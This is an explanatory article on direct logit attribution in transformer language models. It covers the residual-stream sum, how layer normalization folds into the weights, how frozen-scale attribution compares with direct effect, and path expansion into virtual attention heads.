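# Direct logit attribution: its mathematical basis and its origin in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits"

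## The residual stream as a sum of component outputs

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a way of explaining a single language model prediction. It splits the score the model gave to one possible next word into a separate number for each part of the network. The method is based on a description of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

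*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, a source file from the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, illustrates direct logit attribution (DLA) with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". A researcher can use DLA to find which layers are most responsible for the prediction "road" by measuring how much each layer added to that word's score. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses DLA to compare how far two parts of a prompt push a model towards a given next token, and credits the method to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) and later work by Wang and colleagues (2022).

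### From text to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary had about 50,000 entries in the models of the 2021 paper. A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next token at every position.

The model first turns each token into a vector of length $d_\text{model}$ by selecting that token's column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. This length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer.

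An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a value matrix to get $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each position $i$, it then takes a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones, $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get $W_O r_i$. The head computes the weights $A_{i,j}$, which make up the attention pattern, by comparing a query vector $W_Q x_i$ with key vectors $W_K x_j$ and applying softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one.

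An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by an input matrix $W_I$, which typically produces a vector four times as long. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and each result is the activation of one neuron. Finally, it multiplies these activations by an output matrix.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ follows the last block and has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's logit, its raw score. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

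### Unrolling the sum

DLA depends on one feature of this design, the residual connection. A layer's output does not replace the vector that went in; the model adds the two together. Number the attention and MLP layers in order from 1 to $N$, and write $F^n$ for whatever layer $n$ computes. The superscripts count layers and are not powers. The vectors at all positions together start as $x^0 = W_E t$, where $t$ stands for the tokens, and each layer updates them:

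$$x^n = x^{n-1} + F^n(x^{n-1}).$$

After two layers, substituting the first equation into the second gives $x^2 = x^0 + F^1(x^0) + F^2(x^1)$. Carrying on to the end gives

$$x^N = W_E t + \sum_{n=1}^{N} F^n(x^{n-1}).$$

The vector that reaches the unembedding is therefore the embedding plus every layer's output. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. The sum is exact, however complicated the functions $F^n$ are. For GPT-3, which has 96 blocks, it contains 192 layer outputs. Some models also add a vector for the token's position to the embedding, which makes one more term. The models in the 2021 paper add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so their sum has no position term.

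Whether the residual stream is a plain sum of component outputs depends on where the model normalizes its vectors (rescales them to a standard size). The original transformer normalized after every addition, which rescaled everything already in the total. Modern language models usually normalize only the copy that a layer takes as its input, which keeps "an uninterrupted additive path" through the network (*Hierarchical Residuals*, 2026).

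Some recent designs give up the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update as

$$x^{n} = H_\text{res}\, x^{n-1} + H_\text{post}^{\top} F^n(H_\text{pre}\, x^{n-1}),$$

where $x$ now has one row per stream and the three $H$ matrices set how the streams combine. They warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Unrolling this equation still produces a sum, but each layer's output now arrives multiplied by the mixing matrices of all the layers after it. Anyone applying DLA would have to record those matrices and carry them along. In the Attention Residuals design, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on, the weights come from attention over the earlier layers' outputs,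 where the standard stream gives each of them a weight of exactly one.

Even for the standard design, people disagree about how much can be concluded from the sum. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is linear only in the layer outputs. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up, the final vector does not simply shift by $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and its output changes nonlinearly. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on all the others.

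The first half of this objection seems right, and it limits what DLA can show. The sum holds for the vectors recorded on one run and doesn't predict what would happen if one of them changed. The comparison with other networks is less persuasive here, because a sum with one nonzero term leaves nothing to attribute, while a residual network's final vector is spread over hundreds of terms. Hewitt also grants that log probabilities are linear in the final layer's vector, up to a constant shared by all tokens, which is the step DLA relies on most.

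### Heads and neurons as separate terms

The sum so far has one term per layer. To attribute a logit to single attention heads, an attention layer's output must itself be a sum over heads, and the usual way of writing the layer hides this. The paper that introduced the transformer stacks the result vectors $r^{h_1}, r^{h_2}, \dots$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix $W_O^H$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into side-by-side blocks, one for each head:

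$$W_O^H \begin{bmatrix} r^{h_1} \\ r^{h_2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{h_1} & W_O^{h_2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{h_1} \\ r^{h_2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{h_i} r^{h_i}.$$

For example, if two heads produce the single numbers 4 and 5, and the output matrix has columns $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 3)$, the stacked calculation gives $(1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 5,\ 0 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 5) = (14, 15)$. Calculated separately, the first head writes $(4, 0)$ and the second writes $(10, 15)$, which add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones.

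An MLP layer's output can be split in the same way, by dividing its output matrix into single columns. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the matching column, the layer's output is $\sum_k a_k w_k$. The split works despite the nonlinear function because the layer applies that function before multiplying by the output matrix. Each neuron always writes along the same direction $w_k$, and the input affects only the coefficient $a_k$. An attention head, by contrast, can write any vector in a subspace of $d_\text{head}$ dimensions, often 64 or 128. Most models in the 2021 paper had 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, and so a residual stream 768 wide. Adding an MLP layer of the usual size, four times as wide as the stream, would contribute 3,072 neuron terms.

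A head's output can be split further by source position. Combining the steps of attention gives the output at position $i$ as $\sum_j A_{i,j} W_O W_V x_j$, with one term for each source position $j$. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector, and the attention pattern scales the result. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this split to attribute a logit to spans of the prompt.

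### A communication channel without a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no computation itself and one layer can pass information to another only through it. They say a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector back. The stream has many dimensions, so different layers can pass information through different subspaces without interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

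The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. If every MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, then at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many. Elhage and colleagues expected such a compressed vector to be unusually hard to interpret, and gave this as a major reason for tracing the separate flows of information instead of studying the stream directly.

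A researcher also can't expect to learn much by reading the stream one coordinate at a time, because the stream has no privileged basis, at least in theory. A basis is privileged when the architecture gives its individual coordinates a special role. Neuron activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For the residual stream, we can choose any rotation $R$, replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $RW$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $WR^{-1}$. Every stream vector $x$ then becomes $Rx$, every read still returns $WR^{-1}Rx = Wx$, and the model behaves as before with different coordinates. Nelson Elhage, explaining transformers to programmers on the blog Made of Bugs, accordingly treats the stream as an opaque object that layers can only query and update.

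Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates had such outliers. The outliers also appeared in a model whose normalization treats all directions alike. Randomly rotating that model's weights barely changed its loss, so the trained network did not need its particular coordinates. They tentatively attributed the outliers to the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately. *S2D* (2026) collects later evidence for this explanation, including a finding that outliers grow strongly under Adam and much less under plain stochastic gradient descent. *A Comprehensive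 Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* treats whether a basis is privileged as a matter of degree.

This complication does not affect DLA, which takes dot products between a component's output and whole rows of $W_U$. Under the rotation above, these become $W_U R^{-1} R c = W_U c$ for any output $c$, so their values are the same in every basis.

### What the 2021 paper set out to do

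Elhage and colleagues used the residual sum in trying to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would help explain and eventually anticipate safety problems. Earlier researchers had tried the same with a vision model, InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest language models they could find and simplified those too.

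"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Its largest simplification is to omit MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, partly because attention heads posed new problems and partly because the researchers had made much less progress on MLPs. The paper calls this omission a major weakness, and a follow-up note from February 2023 still describes it as the paper's biggest. The paper also omits biases, the constant vectors that layers add, because a model can imitate them with ordinary weights and one extra dimension that always equals one. The main text sets layer normalization aside, treating it as a variable rescaling. The residual sum holds without these simplifications, since MLP layers and biases just add more terms. The simplifications matter when tracing a contribution back through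 the layers that produced it.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their observations were not novel. They named *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which had appeared nine months earlier, as the most striking precedent. Dong and colleagues split the stacked heads into a sum in the same way, then expanded a whole attention network into a sum over paths. Each path picks one head at each layer or skips the layer through an extra "head 0" that leaves its input unchanged. They used the expansion to prove that attention layers stacked without residual connections or MLPs rapidly lose information with depth, until every position holds the same vector. The proof required bounds on the size of the terms, so they had no reason to ask what any particular head had learned. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of trained models to see which tokens raised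 the scores of which others, and they claimed this use of the mathematics for reverse engineering as their contribution.

The paper has 25 authors, and its statement of contributions says that nobody could fully disentangle who developed the framework. It credits Chris Olah, who led the project, with the foundational ideas. Nelson Elhage found evidence that some neurons clear information out of the residual stream, which informed the view of the stream as a communication channel. Neel Nanda improved the account of how heads combine, and Catherine Olsson characterized dozens of individual neurons and heads.

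## Splitting a logit into direct contributions

The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so applying it to each term of the residual sum and adding the results gives the same logits as applying it to the total. Write $c_1, \dots, c_m$ for the component outputs at the position where the model makes its prediction, and leave the final normalization aside for now. Then

$$W_U x^N = W_U \sum_i c_i = \sum_i W_U c_i.$$

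Each vector $W_U c_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token. Call row $t$ of the unembedding $u_t$. The entry for token $t$ is the dot product of the component's output with that row:

$$\text{DLA}_t(c_i) = u_t \cdot c_i.$$

This is the component's direct contribution to the logit of $t$. It is positive when the component's output points partly in the direction of $u_t$ and negative when it points away. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the same formula but writes vectors as rows, which makes $u_t$ a column of $W_U$. TransformerLens also uses that layout.

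### A worked example

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two dimensions, one attention head, one MLP layer and only two tokens to choose between. The row of $W_U$ for "Paris" is $(2, 0)$ and the row for "Rome" is $(0, 1)$. On some prompt the components write the following vectors:

| Component | Output | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
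| Head | (2, −1) | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| MLP | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | (3.5, 1) | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The last row matches the model's logits, which are $W_U$ times the final vector $(3.5, 1)$. The head accounts for most of the preference for Paris, by raising the Paris logit and lowering the Rome logit.

The MLP adds 1 to the Paris logit, which looks like support for Paris until one sees that it adds 1 to Rome as well. Softmax ignores a constant $k$ added to every logit, because the constant cancels:

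$$\frac{e^{z_t + k}}{\sum_s e^{z_s + k}} = \frac{e^k e^{z_t}}{e^k \sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The MLP therefore has no effect on the probabilities in this example. Neither a single logit nor a contribution to it has a natural zero point, so researchers usually attribute the difference between two logits, which equals the difference between the two log probabilities. The contribution of $c$ to the difference between tokens $t$ and $s$ is $(u_t - u_s) \cdot c$. Here $u_t - u_s$ is $(2, -1)$ and the contributions total 6, so the model assigns Paris $e^6$, or about 400, times the probability of Rome.

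What a logit difference measures depends on the choice of the second token. In their 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name, Wang and colleagues used prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda point out in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023) that this leaves out half of the task. The model must also predict that the next word is a name, and a component that raises both names' logits equally contributes nothing to the difference. They instead measure the correct token's logit against the average logit over the vocabulary. The TransformerLens documentation also warns that choosing the tokens is difficult, and recommends looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary as well.

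### Contributions of neurons and source positions

Since an MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, $\sum_k a_k w_k$, its contribution splits in the same way:

$$u_t \cdot \sum_k a_k w_k = \sum_k a_k \,(u_t \cdot w_k).$$

The factor $u_t \cdot w_k$ depends only on the weights. Elhage and colleagues collect these factors for all tokens and neurons in the product of $W_U$ and the MLP's output matrix. This product shows which tokens a neuron promotes, without running the model, and the activation $a_k$ sets the strength on a particular prompt. TransformerLens can also save memory by computing the dot products first and multiplying by the activations afterwards, which avoids storing a full residual-stream vector for every neuron.

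The finer split can show contributions that the layer total hides. If the MLP in the example has two active neurons, one writing $0.5 \cdot (1, 0)$ and the other $1 \cdot (0, 1)$, their contributions to Paris minus Rome are $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel to give the layer's total of 0.

A head's contribution splits by the position it attends to. If the head predicts from position $i$, the part it takes from position $j$ contributes

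$$A_{i,j}\; u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head reads there, after any normalization at the head's input. Chughtai and colleagues used this split to study how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls facts. They wrote 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and divided each head's contribution to the correct answer between the words of the subject ("The Colosseum") and the words of the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if it drew, on average, more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head in the opposite case. Relation heads raised many countries at once with little regard to the subject. Subject heads raised facts about the subject even when the prompt asked for something else: one still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the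 country of".

Other heads drew on both parts of the prompt, and a single number per head would have merged the two contributions. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the split records only the position a head read from, and that earlier layers may already have moved information there from somewhere else. They found signs of this in their own prompts, where the relation words carried some information about the subject.

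### The "logit effect" of head 1:8

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" contains an early published use of the formula, under the name "logit effect". Elhage and colleagues applied it to head 1:8 of a two-layer attention-only model. This is an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For segments of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, they displayed the head's attention pattern together with

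$$\left(W_U W_O^h\, r^h_{\text{pres\_tok}}\right)_{\text{next\_tok}}.$$

Here $W_O^h\, r^h_{\text{pres\_tok}}$ is the head's output $c$ at the present token, and the outer subscript selects the token that actually comes next in the book. The expression is therefore $u_t \cdot c$, where $t$ is that next token.

This case is simpler than most later uses for two reasons. Head 1:8 is in the model's last layer (the paper counts layers from zero), so no other component uses its output, and its direct contribution is its entire contribution to that prediction. The formula also leaves out the final normalization, which any calculation on a standard model must account for.

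### What folds into the weights

Layer normalization transforms the final residual vector $x$ before the unembedding. In full, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$ and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The appendix of the 2021 paper goes through these operations and finds that only one of them is a problem. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, since it just removes the part of $x$ that lies along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix, and adding $\beta$ shifts each logit by a constant. All of this can go into the neighbouring weights. With $M$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean, the logits become

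$$W_U\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\widetilde{W}_U\, x + b, \qquad \widetilde{W}_U = W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,M, \quad b = W_U \beta.$$

The division by $\sigma(x)$ remains because its value changes with the input, so it can't go into any weight matrix. Batch normalization uses a fixed estimate of the standard deviation after training, so it folds away completely. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with it for that reason, but batch normalization performs worse than layer normalization in language models. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that layer normalization and RMSNorm are the same after folding, since both just divide by one number.

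DLA handles that number by recording it. The researcher runs the model, stores the divisor $\sigma(x)$ from the run, and divides every component's output by the same stored value:

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{\tilde{u}_t \cdot c}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\tilde{u}_t$ is row $t$ of $\widetilde{W}_U$. These contributions add up exactly to the model's logit, apart from the constant $b_t$, which belongs to no component. The scale has to come from the whole stream. Normalizing each component by its own size would give a faint output the same length as a strong one, and the parts would no longer add up to the total.

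Dividing all components by the same number does not change how they rank within one prediction. Comparisons between predictions are less reliable because the divisor differs. Heimersheim reports that the standard deviation in GPT-2 Small varies little between prompts, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger.

### Frozen scale and direct effect

In the Paris and Rome example, the final vector is $(3.5, 1)$, so its root mean square is $\sqrt{(3.5^2 + 1^2)/2} \approx 2.57$. Dividing by this value reduces the logit difference from 6 to 2.33. With the scale frozen at this value, each contribution shrinks by the same factor.

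There is another reasonable way to measure what a component does, which is to take its output away and see what happens. The direct effect of $c$ is the change in the logits when the researcher subtracts $c$ from the final residual stream and computes the normalization again:

$$\text{DE}(c) = W_U\,\text{LN}(x) - W_U\,\text{LN}(x - c).$$

The two measures give different answers for Paris minus Rome:

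| Component | Contribution at frozen scale | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.39 | −0.50 |
| Head | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| MLP | 0 | −0.50 |
| Sum | 2.33 | 0.77 |

The embedding's contribution changes sign. Removing the embedding lowers the difference before normalization from 6 to 5, but it also shortens the stream, so the divisor drops from 2.57 to 1.77 and the normalized difference rises to $5 / 1.77 \approx 2.83$. The embedding favors Paris, but it also lengthens the vector, which shrinks every contribution, and here that second effect is larger. The MLP favors neither city, so its whole direct effect comes from the divisor.

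One might expect the gap between the measures to disappear in a real model, where each component is a small part of the stream. It does not. Let $L$ be the logit or logit difference in question, without the constant $b$, and let $x$ be the final vector after subtracting its mean, if the model does that. For a small output $c$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\text{DE}(c) \approx \text{DLA}(c) - L\,\frac{x \cdot c}{|x|^2}.$$

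Both terms shrink in proportion to $c$, so the correction stays as important as before. The fraction $x \cdot c / |x|^2$ is the component's share of the stream's squared length. These shares add up to one, so the corrections add up to $L$. The direct effects of many small components then add up to roughly zero, whatever the model predicted, because shrinking all the outputs together would leave the normalized vector unchanged.

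DLA at the frozen scale divides up the logit the model produced, while the direct effect predicts how the logit would change if someone removed one component from the final stream and left all the others as they were. The direct effect therefore leaves out how components in later layers would normally respond to the removal.

### How large the gap is in GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the disagreement on real text. They calculated both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference between the two was 49.07% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 66%.

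They repeated the calculation on two altered copies of the model. The discrepancy was 57.85% in a copy given further training (ordinary fine-tuning) and 0% in a copy without layer normalization. The zero follows from the definitions, because a constant divisor is the same before and after the subtraction. The fine-tuned copy is a control and confirms that extra training alone does not close the gap. Its apparent increase over the original model's discrepancy may mean little, because the two confidence intervals overlap heavily.

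Baroni and colleagues describe DLA as an approximation to the direct effect, but an average error of half the true effect is serious for a researcher who wants to predict what a removal will do. This figure may overstate the problem for logit differences, though. By the formula above, the correction is proportional to $L$, and a single logit can contain a large offset that all tokens share and that cancels in the softmax. That offset would increase the discrepancy without changing the predicted probabilities.

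Baroni and colleagues removed the normalization by replacing the changing divisor with a fixed average, one normalization layer at a time, and training the model for a while after each replacement. Replacing them all at once broke the model. Using a fixed average is a bigger change than freezing the scale in DLA, which uses the exact value from the run being explained and leaves the logits as they were.

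Loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, rose slightly on web text similar to the training data and on a filtered version of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For GPT-2 Small, it was 3.08 on the web text, against 3.01 for the fine-tuned control, and 2.88 on the filtered Pile, against 2.79 for the original model. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the increase was about 0.03 on both. On the unfiltered Pile, however, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was close to normal, so almost all of the increase came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. In earlier work on GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim found an increase of 0.05 on the Pile and estimated that this was like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

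The altered models were also too confident in general, and neurons that behave like the MLP in the example are part of the reason. Some neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so DLA on a logit difference gives them a value near zero. They can still change the prediction by making the residual stream longer, which raises the divisor and brings all the logits closer together. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues fixed each of three such neurons at its average activation, and the loss rose each time. The same intervention had no effect in the copy without layer normalization. DLA with a frozen scale misses this effect entirely, so a near-zero contribution is poor evidence that a component does nothing.

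### Fixing the scale across two runs

The choice of scale also matters when comparing an intact model with a damaged one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero and measured how the direct contributions of the remaining components changed. They divided by the intact run's scale in both runs. If each run had used its own scale, a component could have appeared to respond to the damage even if its output had not changed.

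If we remove the embedding from the toy model and the head still writes $(2, -1)$, the head's contribution rises from 1.94 to 2.83 with the new divisor. With the old divisor it stays at 1.94, and the remaining 0.89 of the measured logit difference goes into a separate normalization term.

Gupta and colleagues include such a term. In GPT-2 XL, on prompts where the model has to choose between two names, it never exceeded 0.21 logits, or roughly 5% of the intact model's logit difference. This is much smaller than the discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, but the figures measure different things. Gupta and colleagues used logit differences, which exclude any offset shared by both logits, and they averaged a signed quantity over prompts, so positive and negative values could cancel.

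## Direct paths and composed paths to the logits

DLA measures what each component sends directly to the unembedding. It does not show where the component got its information, which may have passed through several other components first. Elhage and colleagues traced this information back to the input tokens by multiplying out the whole model, a technique they called path expansion.

### From zero layers to two

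A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the matrix $W_U W_E$. It can at best learn bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another. The same product appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, and Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path. In those models, it tends to represent pairs that more general rules don't describe, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

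Now add one attention layer. Let $t_j$ be the vector that has a one in the entry for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Substituting the head outputs into the residual sum gives the logits at position $i$:

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{i,j}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j.$$

Each attention head adds one term to the logits. Its attention pattern selects the source tokens, and the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives the effect of each source token on each logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit.

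The formula also explains some odd mistakes, because a head's attention depends on the source and current tokens, while its effect on the logits depends on the source and predicted tokens. If a single head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in".

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read the embedding plus everything the first-layer heads wrote. Multiplying this out gives a term for each single head, as before, and a new term for each pair:

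$$\sum_{h_1, h_2} \sum_{j \le i} (A^{h_2} A^{h_1})_{i,j}\; W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_j.$$

When one attention head moves the output of another, the pair works like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. The product of the two attention patterns determines which positions it reads from, and the product of the two OV matrices determines what it writes. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

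With 12 heads per layer, the expansion of a two-layer attention-only model has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads, or 169 terms in total. With 12 layers, it would have $13^{12}$ terms, about 23 trillion.

### Frozen attention and the obstacle of MLPs

The attention patterns are the only parts of these formulas that are not fixed matrices, and the softmax makes them depend nonlinearly on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of the ones the heads would compute. The second run then involves only matrix multiplication and addition, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This function applies only to the prompt whose patterns were recorded, since changing a token would normally change the patterns.

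Freezing the normalization scales keeps the expansion linear in the same way, but paths through different layers are then divided by different numbers, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

MLP layers stop the expansion because their nonlinear function doesn't distribute over a sum. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero, the neuron's activation is 1. Separately, the heads would produce activations of 3 and 0, so there is no unique way to divide the 1 between them. The expansion still works up to the neuron's input, and it can start again from the neuron's output. In a one-layer model, for example, $W_I W_E$ gives each token's direct contribution to each neuron's input through the residual stream.

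### How DLA groups the paths

A second-layer head's output depends on both the embedding and the first layer. Leaving out normalization, its DLA for token $t$ at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A^{h_2}_{i,j}\; u_t \cdot W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E\, t_j \;+\; \sum_{h_1} \sum_j (A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{i,j}\; u_t \cdot W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_j.$$

DLA's value for a head is the sum of the head's own path and every virtual head that ends in it. DLA therefore assigns each composed path to its last component. In the two-layer example, it reduces 169 terms to 25 numbers: one for the embedding, one for each first-layer head, and one for each second-layer head, with that head's 13 paths added together. "Direct" refers only to the path from a component's output to the logits; the component's input may depend on earlier components. DLA also works with MLP layers because it doesn't need to expand the computation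 that produced a component's output.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, expresses what the method omits in one line. If $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ is what the later layers compute, then

$$\text{logits} = W_U a + W_U R(a),$$

leaving out normalization and what was already in the stream. DLA reports the first term. The second is not all due to the head, though, because the later layers would have written something without it. The head's indirect effect is only the part of $R(a)$ that would change.

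### Value, key and query composition

A later attention head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In value composition, the output passes through the later head's value matrix and the later head moves it to another position, which creates a virtual head. In key composition, the output passes through the key matrix and changes how strongly the later head attends to a source position. In query composition, the output passes through the query matrix and changes which source positions the later head attends to from a given position. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this distinction to disable particular connections in a two-layer model and determine which ones are necessary.

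Only value composition produces separate terms in the expansion of the logits. Key and query composition affect the attention pattern $A^{h_2}$, which is held fixed in the expansion.

Induction heads, such as head 1:8, show why this matters. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley" twice and the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes information about "D" into the residual stream. At the second "D", the induction head's query matches the first "urs" because that position carries information about a preceding "D". Through this key composition, the head attends to the first "urs" and raises the logit of "urs". Elhage and colleagues also tested sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token, and the induction heads still attended to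 the right positions.

DLA credits the induction head for "urs" but gives the previous-token head no credit for its part in the mechanism. The previous-token head also writes output at the second "D", where the model makes its prediction, but that output is about whatever came before "D". Its useful output was at the first "urs", and it affected the logits only by changing where the induction head attended. To see this, Elhage and colleagues had to expand both the logits and the attention scores into paths.

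### Testing whether virtual heads matter

Elhage and colleagues estimated how much paths of each length contributed to a two-layer model's performance. They could not simply delete the virtual heads, because these exist only in the expanded equations. Their algorithm instead runs the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
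3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The logits now include the single-head terms.
4. Repeat. Each further run includes paths through one more head.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of that path length. Virtual heads made little difference in this model, and among the single-head terms, those from the second layer mattered more. This result is not evidence against key or query composition, because every run after the first uses attention patterns from the intact model. Those patterns reflect the previous-token head's effect on where the induction heads attend, even in runs where its output never entered the residual stream.

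Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers and because a virtual head could handle a task too small to justify using a whole ordinary head.

A later correction to "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" changed a diagram of how strongly each pair of heads in this model composed. The diagram estimated this from the size of the product of the heads' weight matrices relative to the sizes of the separate matrices. It had appeared to show only key composition, and only with one first-layer head. A software bug had reordered the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the measured size. The corrected diagram showed more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that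 diagram, so the result about virtual heads still stands.

### When one head erases another

Even when DLA is exact, value composition can make it misleading. With the earlier unembedding rows, $(2, 0)$ for Paris and $(0, 1)$ for Rome, and no normalization, a head that writes $(2, -1)$ contributes $+5$ to the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference. A later head reads this vector and writes $-0.9$ times it, $(-1.8, 0.9)$, which contributes $-4.5$. The two outputs sum to $(0.2, -0.1)$, which contributes only $0.5$.

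DLA attributes to the first head a 5-point increase in the logit difference in favor of Paris, and to the second a 4.5-point decrease. However, removing the first head would lower the difference by only 0.5, because the second head would then have nothing to erase. In the path expansion, the $-4.5$ belongs to the virtual head made of both heads, but DLA assigns it to the second head alone.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that real models do this to free up space in the residual stream. Some neurons had output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote back a negative version of what they read. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They used the ratio $a \cdot b / |b|^2$, which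 is 0.1 in the toy example, to measure how much of a head's output $b$ was present in a later stream vector $a$.

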